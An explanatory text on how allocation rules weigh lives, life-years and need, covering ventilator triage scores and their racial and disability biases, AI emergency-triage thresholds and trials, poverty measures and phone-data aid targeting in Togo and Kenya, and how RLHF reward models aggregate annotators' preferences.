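Most protocols used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) to estimate a patient's chance of survival. The lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, brain and blood clotting are each scored from 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 24. A higher total means a sicker patient.

New York's guidelines, which date from 2015, ranked patients by SOFA and ignored how long they might live after recovering. A model policy from the University of Pittsburgh, by the physicians Douglas White and Bernard Lo, added points for a short expected lifespan. In its version of April 2020, the points were:

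| Points | SOFA score | Outlook if the patient survives the acute illness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 6 | |
| 2 | 6–8 | death expected within five years |
| 3 | 9–11 | |
| 4 | 12 or more | death expected within one year |

Staff add the points from the two columns, and the patient with the lowest total gets the ventilator. Totals of 1 to 3 form the highest-priority group, 4 and 5 the middle group, and 6 to 8 the lowest.

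Suppose a hospital has two ventilators for three patients, each of whom will die without one. The survival chances and lifespans here are invented.

| Patient | SOFA | Chance of survival on a ventilator | Years of life if she or he survives | Expected life-years | Pittsburgh points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, 70 | 5 | 80% | 10 | 8.0 | 1 |
| Martin, 60, with heart failure | 7 | 70% | 4 | 2.8 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
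| Leah, 30 | 10 | 50% | 45 | 22.5 | 3 |

Let $s_i$ be the amount by which a ventilator raises patient $i$'s chance of survival, and $L_i$ the years that patient would then live. Saving the most lives means choosing the group of patients with the largest $\sum s_i$, a headcount in which each person who leaves hospital alive counts once. Saving the most life-years means choosing the group with the largest $\sum s_i L_i$, a sum weighted by the years each patient would live.

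The headcount favors Ruth and Martin over Ruth and Leah, by 1.5 expected survivors to 1.3. The sum favors Ruth and Leah, by 30.5 expected life-years to 10.8. New York's method also selects Ruth and Martin, while Pittsburgh's selects Ruth and Leah because Martin's two extra points put him behind Leah.

However, the Pittsburgh total only roughly tracks life-years. Ruth and Leah both get no points for lifespan, although Leah would live 35 years longer. If Martin's doctors expected him to live six years instead of four, he would lose his two extra points and overtake Leah. His expected gain would rise by only 1.4 life-years, and the hospital would be giving up 18.3 life-years to treat him. The five-year line works like the cut-off in a headcount. Like the five-year limit in Britain's liver score, it ignores any survival beyond five years.

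### How well SOFA predicted death

American hospitals largely avoided formal rationing of ventilators in 2020, so researchers tested triage protocols on the records of patients who had received normal care.

SOFA was a weak predictor of death in COVID-19 patients. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* compares the two in 2,648 consecutive adults admitted to one health system in the north-eastern United States. Age alone had an AUROC of 0.795, which means that a randomly chosen patient who died would be older than a randomly chosen survivor about four times in five. (A useless predictor scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.) SOFA did significantly worse. A hospital that cared only about the number of survivors would therefore have had good reason to rank COVID-19 patients by age, which is a problem for anyone who wants to count lives without favouring the young.

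In one of several studies that looked at race, *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System*, staff scored 498 adults in intensive care during a regional surge, in case rationing became necessary. The scoring system was meant to save both lives and life-years. It placed Black patients in the lowest priority group at nearly twice the rate of all other patients.

That gap alone doesn't show that the scores were wrong, since an accurate score would also give low priority to a group of patients who were less likely to survive. In *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) studied 95,549 intensive-care patients and found that Black patients died in hospital less often than White patients with the same SOFA score. The score therefore overstated Black patients' risk, and protocols that relied on it would have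 wrongly given some of them lower priority.

Two studies of COVID-19 patients in the Yale New Haven Health System find higher SOFA scores among Black patients. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* covers 2,320 patients, 617 of them Black. Black patients had higher odds than White patients of scoring 6 or more, the threshold at which the Pittsburgh table assigns two points instead of one. Hispanic patients did not. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, which covers 2,554 patients, finds no significantly higher death rate among Black patients despite their higher scores. The two groups of patients probably overlap, so together the studies are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be, and the lack of a significant difference in death rates does not prove equal risk. Most of the evidence comes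 from the much larger study by Miller and colleagues.

One likely source of the error is the kidney component, which uses creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Chronic kidney disease raises creatinine permanently and is more common among Black Americans, so a patient can receive points for a condition that has little to do with the acute illness. Better calibration could fix that, but it would not resolve critics' objection to the lifespan column. If poverty and poor medical care have shortened a person's life expectancy, a rule that maximises life-years will give that person lower priority for a ventilator, and will do so more reliably as forecasts become more accurate.

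### Disability and expected lifespan

Disability-rights groups made a similar objection. Many disabled people have shorter life expectancies, so a rule that counts life-years ranks them lower even if they are just as likely to recover from pneumonia. The philosopher John Harris had called this double jeopardy in the 1980s, because someone who has the bad luck to have a life-shortening condition then loses out on treatment for a different illness because of it. The groups also distrusted the forecasts, since doctors may underestimate how long and how well disabled people live.

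SOFA itself drew complaints because its brain component uses the Glasgow Coma Scale, on which patients score lower if they can't speak intelligibly. Someone with cerebral palsy who has never been able to speak could get points for brain failure even if nothing new was wrong.

The complaints went to the Office for Civil Rights in the US Department of Health and Human Services, and they led to quick changes in 2020:

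- Alabama withdrew a plan from 2010 that described people with severe intellectual disabilities as poor candidates for ventilators.
- Pennsylvania, whose guidelines resembled the Pittsburgh model, stopped lowering people's priority automatically for particular disabilities and required an individual assessment.
- Tennessee told hospitals not to hold it against patients if age or disability meant they would need a resource for longer.
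- Utah dropped long-term life expectancy as a criterion and told hospitals to adjust their organ-failure scores for disabled patients where necessary.

Even when only lives are counted, these changes can lead to worse outcomes. Suppose one patient with an 80% chance of survival needs a ventilator for twenty days, while two patients with a 50% chance each need it for only ten. Treating the two would save one life on average, compared with 0.8 for treating the one. A hospital that follows Tennessee's rule will sometimes save fewer people than it could.

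Ignoring lifespan means choosing Ruth and Martin from the three patients, so Leah goes without. That choice adds 0.2 expected survivors and gives up 19.7 expected life-years. Leah's best argument is the one made for younger liver patients, that she has had less of her life so far, which she can make without mentioning anyone's disability. The Pittsburgh policy gave this some weight by using age bands to break ties in favor of the younger patient, but Leah and Martin would not be tied.

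The case for counting life-years is stronger when a patient's expected lifespan is very short. Few people would give the last ventilator to a patient with a month to live rather than to one with decades, if both were equally likely to come off it. Some protocols therefore kept a short life-expectancy cutoff, such as one year, and dropped the five-year one. White and Lo themselves moved in this direction in 2021, when they proposed rejecting longer-term life expectancy as a criterion and adding a prioritarian correction to the scores of patients from disadvantaged areas.

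### Reserving part of the supply

In April 2020, the economists Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and Bumin Yenmez circulated the first version of a paper proposing a way to avoid putting everything into one score. Under their proposal, a hospital divides its units into reserve categories, and each category has its own ranking of patients (summarised in Aziz and Brandl, *Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing*, 2021).

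A hospital could, for example, allocate 60% of its ventilators by SOFA score, 20% by SOFA score among patients from poor areas and 20% among essential workers. Before the pandemic, task forces in New York and Minnesota decided not to give essential workers priority, partly because these workers might have taken most of the ventilators. Sönmez points out that the task forces could have given essential workers priority for only a fraction of the supply.

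The difficult cases are patients who qualify in more than one category. Suppose a hospital has four ventilators, two open to everyone and two reserved for its staff. Six patients each need one. From best score to worst, they are a nurse, a teacher, a porter, a driver, a surgeon and a cook. The nurse, porter and surgeon work at the hospital.

| Order of allocation | Open ventilators | Reserved ventilators | First to miss out |
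|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | nurse, teacher, porter, driver | | surgeon |
| Reserved ventilators first | teacher, driver | nurse, porter | surgeon |
| Open ventilators first | nurse, teacher | porter, surgeon | driver |

If the hospital fills the reserved places first, the reserve changes nothing, because it goes to staff who would have got a ventilator anyway. If it fills the open places first, the reserve gives the surgeon a ventilator that would otherwise have gone to the driver. Either way, the hospital could truthfully announce that it set aside half its ventilators for staff. Boston ran into this problem when it reserved half of each school's seats for children who lived nearby. The order in which the city filled the seats left the reserve with almost no effect.

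Overlapping categories can also waste ventilators. If one ventilator is reserved for staff and another for people from poor areas, a nurse from a poor area qualifies for both, while a neighbour with a different job qualifies only for the second. If the nurse takes the second ventilator, the neighbour gets nothing and the staff ventilator stands idle. Aziz and Brandl treat rationing as a matching problem, much like kidney exchange. A program can then look for an assignment that uses as many units as possible while respecting the priorities. They also want the method to be strategyproof, meaning that patients cannot gain by misreporting their categories.

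A reserve is easier to negotiate than a weight because people can argue about a share of the supply without saying how many life-years equal one life. A reserve still involves a trade-off. If the driver has a 60% chance of survival and the surgeon 50%, filling the open places first lowers the expected number of survivors by 0.1. The usual reason for favouring hospital staff is that they can go back to saving others, but someone who has just spent weeks on a ventilator is unlikely to return to work before the surge is over. Rewarding staff for the risks they took is a better reason, but it has nothing to do with how many people survive.

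### Missed illnesses and false alarms

Emergency departments ration attention by sorting patients by urgency as they arrive. Under-triage ranks a seriously ill patient too low, which delays treatment. Over-triage ranks a patient too high, which takes staff and beds from others. In a paper published in 2023, Dana Sax and colleagues analyzed more than 5.3 million visits to 21 American hospitals. Triage staff, working without AI, had placed 3.3% of patients too low and 28.9% too high, or nearly nine over-triage errors for every under-triage error.

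Hospitals are now testing machine-learning models that estimate each patient's risk from age, vital signs, medical history and the triage nurse's notes. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and other digital triage. In four studies of adults, the models predicted critical illness or deterioration with a pooled AUROC of 0.874. In each of the four, the model's AUROC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher than that of conventional triage.

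A higher AUROC means that the model is better at ranking patients by risk. It doesn't measure how many mistakes the model will make when it decides whom to treat as urgent. To estimate that, Ashour and colleagues projected results for 10,000 visits and got 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms.

Ashour and colleagues calculated these changes from the accuracy that earlier studies had reported at particular settings. Where a study did not report how common critical illness was, they typically assumed 5% to 10% of visits. They describe the results, which nobody observed in a hospital, as illustrations.

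A rule that counts errors rejects the tool, since it always adds more false alarms than it removes missed cases. A rule that weights errors by severity may accept it. Let $w$ be the harm of a missed case divided by the harm of a false alarm. The tool reduces total harm if

$$w > \frac{\text{extra false alarms}}{\text{missed cases avoided}}.$$

The review gives the two ranges without saying which ends belong together, so there are four possible pairings:

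| Pairing | Missed cases avoided | Extra false alarms | Change in number of errors | Break-even $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end with low end | 12 | 45 | +33 | 3.8 |
| High end with high end | 38 | 120 | +82 | 3.2 |
| Best case | 38 | 45 | +7 | 1.2 |
| Worst case | 12 | 120 | +108 | 10 |

It is natural to pair the low figures with each other and the high figures with each other, because a more sensitive setting usually catches more illness and raises more false alarms. The tool is then worthwhile if missing a critical illness is about four times as bad as a false alarm, though in the worst case it has to be more than ten times as bad. Most doctors would probably accept even the higher ratio for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, who goes back to the waiting room.

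Ashour and colleagues also assigned costs to the errors and found that the savings from fewer missed cases could outweigh the cost of the extra alarms. That result depends heavily on the inputs, because they assumed that a missed case costs more than a false alarm.

The break-even weight also varies between hospitals. Suppose a tool catches an extra 3% of critically ill patients and wrongly flags an extra 1% of everyone else. If 5% of 10,000 visitors are critically ill, it avoids 15 missed cases and adds 95 false alarms, so the break-even weight is 6.3. If 10% are critically ill, it avoids 30 missed cases and adds 90 false alarms, so the weight falls to 3. The same software could therefore be a good purchase for a major trauma centre and a poor one for a small-town hospital, even if the two agreed about how bad each error is.

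A false alarm delays care for other patients, even if it seems harmless to the patient it flags. If each alarm makes ten other patients wait six minutes longer, 120 alarms add 120 hours of waiting. These are small harms spread over many people, and a department that logs only the critical illnesses it misses will not see them. Ashour and colleagues assume that workload rises in proportion to the number of alarms, but in a crowded department the last few alarms of the evening may do much more harm than the first few, especially if nurses have started to ignore them.

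### The weight inside a warning threshold

Hospitals choose the level of predicted risk at which the software raises an alarm. This threshold implies a weight $w$, though few hospitals write its value down.

Take a patient whose chance of critical illness is $p$. Without an alarm, the expected harm is $p \times w$, counting one false alarm as one unit. With an alarm, it is $(1-p) \times 1$. Raising the alarm is better when $p\,w > 1-p$, so the right threshold is

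$$t = \frac{1}{1+w}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad w = \frac{1-t}{t}.$$

A threshold of 50% treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, as an error count does. A threshold of 10% treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm, 5% as 19 times and 2% as 49 times. If a hundred patients each have an 8% risk, software set at 10% will raise no alarms and miss about eight critical illnesses. Software set at 5% will catch all of those illnesses but raise about 92 false alarms. Whoever sets the threshold chooses between these outcomes, and that person may be an engineer trying to meet an accuracy target.

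The formula works only if the predicted risks are accurate. If a model predicts a 5% risk for a group of patients whose true risk is 10%, a 5% threshold is in effect a 10% threshold for them. The hospital is then treating a missed illness as nine times as bad as a false alarm in that group, but 19 times as bad for everyone else. Miller and colleagues found an error of this general type in SOFA. Ashour and colleagues report that many studies of AI triage leave out calibration, the check that would reveal it.

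Apps that advise people at home tend to be set cautiously. In the studies that Ashour and colleagues reviewed, symptom checkers caught more than 90% of urgent cases but sent many people to hospital unnecessarily. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 AI models that give a probability for each triage category. The best ones triaged 72.1% of 233 synthetic cases correctly. At an error margin of 5%, the best model could determine for about half of users whether they had an emergency, using only basic facts about them and their answers to a few warning questions. Bontrup suggests choosing the margin separately for each setting. A looser margin would shorten the questionnaire for more users but lead to more mistakes, and whoever chooses it should also decide how many of those mistakes may be missed emergencies.

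Some counting remains even with a carefully chosen $w$, because the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will need intensive care, and every missed case has the same weight. A delay that shortens someone's life by forty years counts the same as one that causes a few uncomfortable hours.

### Trials with real patients

Evidence that AI triage improves patients' health is still limited. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* gives few examples of AI directly improving care rather than only predicting outcomes. One is a tool that flagged patients who might need an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The tool reduced the number of missed recordings and helped doctors detect more treatable heart-rhythm problems within 48 hours.

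The most dramatic results come from *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026), a study of 18,000 adults at a hospital in Istanbul. Nurses triaged a third of them with an AI system called Infermedica. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester Triage System, a standard method based on flowcharts.

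There are good reasons to doubt that the software saved those lives. The study left out patients who needed immediate life-saving treatment, the patients most likely to die. 20% of the Manchester group were at high risk by a common set of clinical criteria, but only 9.9% of the Infermedica group were, so the groups may have differed from the start. The table of medical errors also lists 6,000 patients per group, although the reviewers read only 300 files from each. Boğa himself warns against drawing causal conclusions.

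A Swedish randomised trial is more convincing and found a much smaller effect. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied ambulance dispatchers who had one ambulance free and at least two low-priority patients waiting. In a randomly chosen half of these situations, the software showed the dispatcher which patient had the highest predicted risk. The researchers checked whether the first ambulance had gone to the patient with the worst vital signs, using a standard score called NEWS.

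Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the right patient in 68.3% of situations with the software, compared with 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time, partly because ties counted as correct. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues say that rerunning their method for filling in missing data can move the p-value above or below the significance threshold. Dispatchers followed the software about 81% of the time. If they had always followed it, an estimated 72.2% of the ambulances would have gone to the right patient.

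The risk score in this trial was an explicit weighted sum of four predictions. An abnormal first examination had a weight of 4, a journey to hospital with lights and sirens 2, and treatment by the ambulance crew 1. The last prediction, also with a weight of 1, combined admission to hospital within three days with death within 30 days. The researchers chose these weights to make the score behave like NEWS, not because they thought a journey with lights and sirens mattered twice as much as a death. A dispatch centre that copied the software would still adopt the same weights.

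The trial's main outcome was a count of errors, in which sending the ambulance to the wrong patient was one error whether that patient was slightly or far less ill than the other. Spangler and colleagues also measured the size of the difference in illness. When dispatchers had the software, the patient who got the first ambulance scored on average 1.08 NEWS points higher than those left waiting, compared with 0.62 points when they did not. The increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), and the trial was not designed to show whether the software helped anyone live longer.

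## Cash aid for the most people or the poorest people

Governments often measure poverty by counting the people whose income is below a poverty line. An official who wants to lower that number has a reason to help people just under the line, since a small grant is enough to lift each of them over it. Sen (1976), in *Poverty*, proposed a replacement for this headcount, objecting that the headcount doesn't reflect how far below the line people are and so stays the same when the poorest become poorer.

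### What a poverty count rewards

Suppose the poverty line is 100, three people have incomes of 95, 95 and 20, and an agency has 10 to give away. Giving 5 to each of the two people with 95 brings them up to the line and cuts the number of people in poverty from three to one. Giving all 10 to the poorest person leaves all three in poverty.

In 1984 the economists James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke published a formula that covers both the headcount and its main rivals:

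$$P_\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,y_i<z}\left(\frac{z-y_i}{z}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $y_i$ is person $i$'s income, $z$ is the poverty line and $n$ is the size of the population. The fraction in brackets is the person's gap, the shortfall as a share of the line. If $\alpha$ is 0, every poor person counts as 1 and the formula gives the headcount as a share of the population. If $\alpha$ is 1 it adds up the gaps, and if $\alpha$ is 2 it squares them first, so that deep poverty counts for much more. Leaving out the division by $n$, the example looks like this:

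| What the agency does | Headcount | Sum of gaps | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0.90 | 0.645 |
| Gives 5 to each person at 95 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.640 |
| Gives 10 to the person at 20 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.495 |
| Takes 10 from the person at 20 and gives 5 to each of the others | 1 | 0.90 | 0.810 |

The sum of gaps falls by 0.10 whoever gets the money, so it ranks the two grants equally. The sum of squared gaps falls by 0.15 if the poorest person gets the money and by 0.005 if the other two do. In this example, the grant to the poorest person ranks higher for any $\alpha$ above 1, and the order reverses for any $\alpha$ below 1. The headcount's most troubling result is in the last row, where it improves just as much even though the agency pays for the grants by taking money from the poorest person.

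Ordinary policies can have the same effect. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank book, gives the example of a government raising the price of a good that people just below the poverty line produce and very poor people buy. The higher price lifts some producers over the line, so the headcount falls even though the poorest consumers become poorer.

Sen kept the headcount in his own index, which combines it with the average shortfall of the poor and the inequality among them. Including it seems right, because a country with a million poor people has a bigger problem than one with a thousand equally poor people. But it is a mistake to use the count alone to decide who gets the next grant.

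### Choosing recipients by phone in Togo

An agency has to know people's incomes to apply any of these formulas. When Togo's government launched an emergency cash programme called Novissi in April 2020, it had no register of household incomes and no time to build one. It began with informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, because the lockdown had stopped many of them from working. About 510,000 people received roughly $20 a month for three months.

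The government then joined the charity GiveDirectly to extend the programme to the rural poor. It wanted to pay the poorest people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative districts, and had enough money for 29% of those who registered. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they chose the recipients:

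1. They ranked the cantons by wealth, using estimates that other researchers had made from satellite images.
2. They interviewed 8,915 mobile subscribers in the eligible areas by phone and estimated each person's daily consumption from 12 facts about their assets and household. This is a proxy means test, a common way to rank households whose incomes nobody records.
3. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the result of that test from phone records, such as where people made calls, how much they called at night and how they used mobile money.
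4. They used the model to score all the other subscribers, and the programme paid the registrants with the lowest scores.

Both stages of prediction were imprecise. The means test explained 48% of the variation in consumption in a national survey, and the phone model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.41 with the means test.

Aiken and colleagues compared the phone model with other methods by simulating payments to 29% of the people in their survey. For each method, they calculated the exclusion error, which is the share of the poorest 29% that the method missed. They repeated the comparison for an imaginary national programme, using an earlier survey that had measured consumption directly.

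| Method | Poorest 29% missed, rural programme | Poorest 29% missed, national simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Farm workers, the poorest occupation | 59% | 48% |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 78% | 76% |
| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
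| Proxy means test | not tested | 37% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |

The phone model did best in the rural programme, though it still missed more than half of the poorest people. In the national simulation, paying farm workers would have missed slightly fewer of the poorest than the phone model. Novissi's original rule did worse than a lottery at finding the poorest, but the government had designed it to help people who had lost work.

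These figures cover only phone owners. In rural Togo, 71% of men but only 33% of women had a phone, so an audit of subscribers that finds no bias against women leaves out most rural women. Many others were never ranked. About 40% of eligible voters in the 100 cantons tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded.

The model also needed recent data. When Aiken and colleagues used a model and phone records that were about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were among the poorest fell by 10% to 14%, which removed most of the advantage over geographic targeting.

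Phone records have also come close to conventional surveys elsewhere. *Poverty Mapping* (2026) reviews a study of a programme for ultra-poor households, in which a phone-based model had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.71 for a ranking by consumption and 0.73 for one by assets. Better surveys cost money that could have gone to recipients. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) analyses a hypothetical programme in Ethiopia, where an agency can spend its budget on collecting data about more households, paying more households or giving larger grants. If an interview costs $5 and a grant is $100, for example, interviewing 1,000 households costs as much as 50 grants. The interviews are worth doing only if targeting the remaining grants better adds more benefit than those 50 grants would have provided.

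### Counting mistakes and weighing them

*AllotNet* (2026) describes research on choosing aid recipients as "largely a literature of error rates". Each poor person who misses out on aid counts as one exclusion error. In the Togo study, where the cut-off was about $1.17 a day, leaving out someone who lived on $1.10 counted the same as leaving out someone who lived on 50 cents.

Aiken and colleagues therefore also calculated a measure of total welfare:

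$$U = \sum_i \frac{(y_i+b_i)^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho}, \qquad \rho = 3,$$

where $y_i$ is a person's consumption and $b_i$ is the grant, if any. This is a prioritarian rule in form. With $\rho = 3$, a small gain for someone with half as much to live on counts eight times as much.

An invented example shows how the two measures can give different results. One person lives on $0.50 a day, two live on $1.10, and a fourth, just above the cut-off, lives on $1.25. The agency can give $0.50 a day to two of them.

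| People paid | Poor people missed | Gain in $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both people on $1.10 | 1 of 3 | 0.44 |
| The person on $0.50 and the person on $1.25 | 2 of 3 | 1.66 |

Paying the two people on $1.10 produces fewer errors, but paying the person on $0.50 adds nearly four times as much welfare, because helping that person is worth about seven times as much as helping someone on $1.10. Paying the person on $1.25 instead of someone on $1.10 adds a full error to the count, although the grant still does 72% as much good.

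Something like this happened in the national simulation, where the exclusion errors of phone-based, geographic and asset-based targeting ranged from 46% to 55%, but all three reached about the same maximum welfare. The comparison isn't exact, because Aiken and colleagues calculated each method's maximum welfare using the number of recipients that was best for that method, but calculated all the error rates with 29% of people paid. In the rural programme, the phone model did best on both measures.

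The result also depends on $\rho$. If $\rho$ were 0, $U$ would be the sum of everyone's consumption, and every method would score the same because each hands out the same amount of money. With any $\rho$ above 0, a method scores higher if it gives the money to poorer people. In the formula, each dollar of aid adds exactly one dollar to the recipient's consumption, but a family that buys a cow or starts a shop may eventually gain more than one that can only buy food.

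### Need and gain in Kenya

Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, asked whether the people who most need cash also gain most from it. They used a randomised trial in 653 villages in western Kenya. In the treated villages, GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded, gave every household with a thatched roof about $1,000, or 75% of a household's average annual spending.

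The researchers took 16 facts about each of 4,749 households from a survey done before the grants, such as household size, livestock and the number of meals eaten the day before. They used a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees to predict from these facts how much each household would consume per person without a grant, and how much a grant would raise the household's total consumption. The method estimated the effect of a grant by comparing similar households in villages with and without grants. To avoid making the results look better than they should, the researchers never used a household's own outcome to make predictions for that household.

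They then split the households in half twice, once by predicted need and once by predicted gain. Only 26% of the neediest half were also in the half with the largest gains, compared with the 50% that chance would produce. The overlap was 45% when they used income instead of consumption.

| | Neediest half | Half with the largest gains |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly consumption per person without a grant | about $500 | about $910 |
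| Rise in the household's yearly consumption | $247 | $405 |
| Average household size | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Households headed by women | 43% | 20% |

(The dollar figures are adjusted for local prices.)

A large part of this difference comes from household size. GiveDirectly paid every household the same amount, and larger households gained more in total. Dividing by average household size gives a rise of about $83 per person in the neediest half and $67 in the other group. So choosing the households with the largest gains partly means choosing households with more people, each of whom gains a little less. The conflict between need and gain might be much weaker in a programme that paid per person.

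Haushofer and colleagues looked for the best recipients overall by adding up the function $W(y) = (1-e^{-ry})/r$ for every person. A higher $r$ gives more priority to the poor. The table's first column shows, for each $r$, how much more a small gain counts for someone at $500 than for someone at $910.

| Weight at $500 relative to $910 | $r$ | Share of the neediest half chosen | Share of the largest-gain half chosen |
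|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 26% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 0.0005 | 43% | 79% |
| 1.5 | 0.001 | 54% | 68% |
| 22 | 0.0075 | 91% | 35% |
| 470 | 0.015 | 96% | 29% |

Haushofer and colleagues conclude that choosing by need alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". The table supports this, since the ideal list closely matches the neediest half only when a dollar counts more than 20 times as much at $500 as at $910. But an agency that can't draw up the ideal list may have to choose between two simpler lists, the neediest half and the half with the largest gains. Based on the group averages, the neediest half becomes the better choice once its gains count about 1.6 times as much as the other group's, a fairly modest preference for the poor.

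The estimates also changed a lot between versions. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) reported in a working paper that 64% of the ideal recipients would be outside the neediest half even at $r = 0.015$. In the published version, that figure is 4%.

Predicting gains is much harder than predicting need, and a poor method can badly mislead an agency. The researchers tried ordinary regression, a standard tool for choosing aid recipients. It predicted that consumption would rise by $821 in the half of households it expected to gain the most. The actual rise was $351, compared with $335 in the half it classed as neediest. An agency that relied on this method to find the largest gains would have passed over poorer households for a difference of only $16.

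The comparison also depends on which outcome is measured. On an index of skipped meals and hunger, the neediest half gained about as much as the half with the largest gains, so a food programme would have little reason to favour others over the poorest.

The researchers warn that choosing recipients by how much they would gain could deepen existing inequalities. Widows and households with few working-age adults gained less from the cash, perhaps because they had fewer chances to invest it. The researchers suggest that such households may need longer support or another kind of help. That is a good answer if the other help exists, but a widow who loses a grant because another programme was promised is worse off if that programme never arrives.

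### Reading the weights from a programme

A government that favours poor households may do so because it gives them more weight, or because it expects them to gain more. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a way to tell these apart. They start from the order in which a programme ranks households and assume that it reflects

$$\text{priority}_i = \mu_i \times \bigl(\text{gain in consumption}_i + \lambda_1\,\text{gain in health}_i + \lambda_2\,\text{gain in schooling}_i + C\bigr),$$

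where $\mu_i$ is the weight on household $i$, the $\lambda$s are the values of health and schooling relative to consumption, and $C$ is any value in helping a household apart from those gains. A randomised trial provides estimates of the gains. The researchers then search for the weights that make the programme's actual ranking most likely.

They applied the method to PROGRESA, a large Mexican anti-poverty programme. PROGRESA gave indigenous households priority, but this doesn't show that it gave them a higher weight, because they also gained much more from the programme. An earlier version of the study, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), estimated that the ranking implied a weight 11.7% lower for indigenous households than for others. A gain of 100 for an indigenous household therefore counted the same as a gain of about 88 for an otherwise similar household.

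The ranking also implied 5.7% more weight for each extra person in a household and 32.8% less if the head of the household had a high-school education. Each 1% of extra income lowered the weight by 0.14%, so a household with half the income of another got only about 10% more weight. The formula for Togo makes a small gain count eight times as much for someone with half the consumption. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 10% comes on top of any extra value that the PROGRESA analysis already gave to consumption gains among the poor. Even so, two programmes that both aim at the poor can differ widely in how much extra weight they give poorer households.

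The 11.7% figure doesn't show that Mexican officials cared less about indigenous families, because they may not have known how much each group would gain, or may have valued something the formula leaves out. The method assigns no value to outcomes the analyst omits. If officials favoured a group the analyst left out, that preference may show up as a weight on income or education. The method also needs trial data on people the programme would normally exclude, which few programmes collect.

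The method may be most useful for showing officials what their stated values would require. A planner who cared only about schooling should have favoured richer households than PROGRESA did, and one who cared only about health should have favoured indigenous households. The researchers also surveyed Mexican residents in 2021 about who should get such aid, and the answers implied weights similar to the programme's.

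*AllotNet* proposes a model that learns moral judgements about humanitarian aid from people's choices. It was tested on an artificial population whose preferences were set in advance. This can show whether the model recovers known preferences, but an agency would still have to ask real people for theirs.

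## Training chatbots on pooled preferences

Companies that build chatbots show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the chatbot to write more answers like the ones people picked. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A choice shows which answer someone prefers but not how much that person stands to gain or lose. When a company pools choices from many people, one person's mild preference can therefore cancel out another's urgent need.

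### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and from examples of good answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out the standard procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. Annotators compare answers. For a prompt $x$, each annotator sees two answers and marks the better one.
2. The company fits a reward model, a program that gives each answer $y$ a score $r(x,y)$. It adjusts the scores until the formula $P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$ matches the annotators' choices as closely as possible. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability.
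3. The company trains the chatbot to write high-scoring answers without moving too far from its starting point. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

The formula in step 2 is the Bradley–Terry model, which Freedman and colleagues fitted to people's choices between kidney patients. A patient's weight in that study corresponds to $e^{r}$ here.

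The reward model gives each answer a single score, as if one person had made all the choices. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this imaginary person a "mythical user". Real annotators differ in income, taste and knowledge, and the reward model usually has no information about who made which choice.

### Why the scores follow a Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when people disagree, the reward model learns to rank answers by Borda count, a voting score equal to the share of pairwise comparisons an option wins. They assumed that the company has unlimited data and picks the pairs at random from a fixed set of answers.

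The main step is short. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of people who choose answer $a$ over answer $b$. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

$$\sum_b \sigma(r(a)-r(b)) = \sum_b p(a,b).$$

If the left side were smaller, raising $r(a)$ slightly would improve the fit. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating each rival, so its predicted total of wins is higher. Its actual total must then be higher too, which means it has a higher Borda count.

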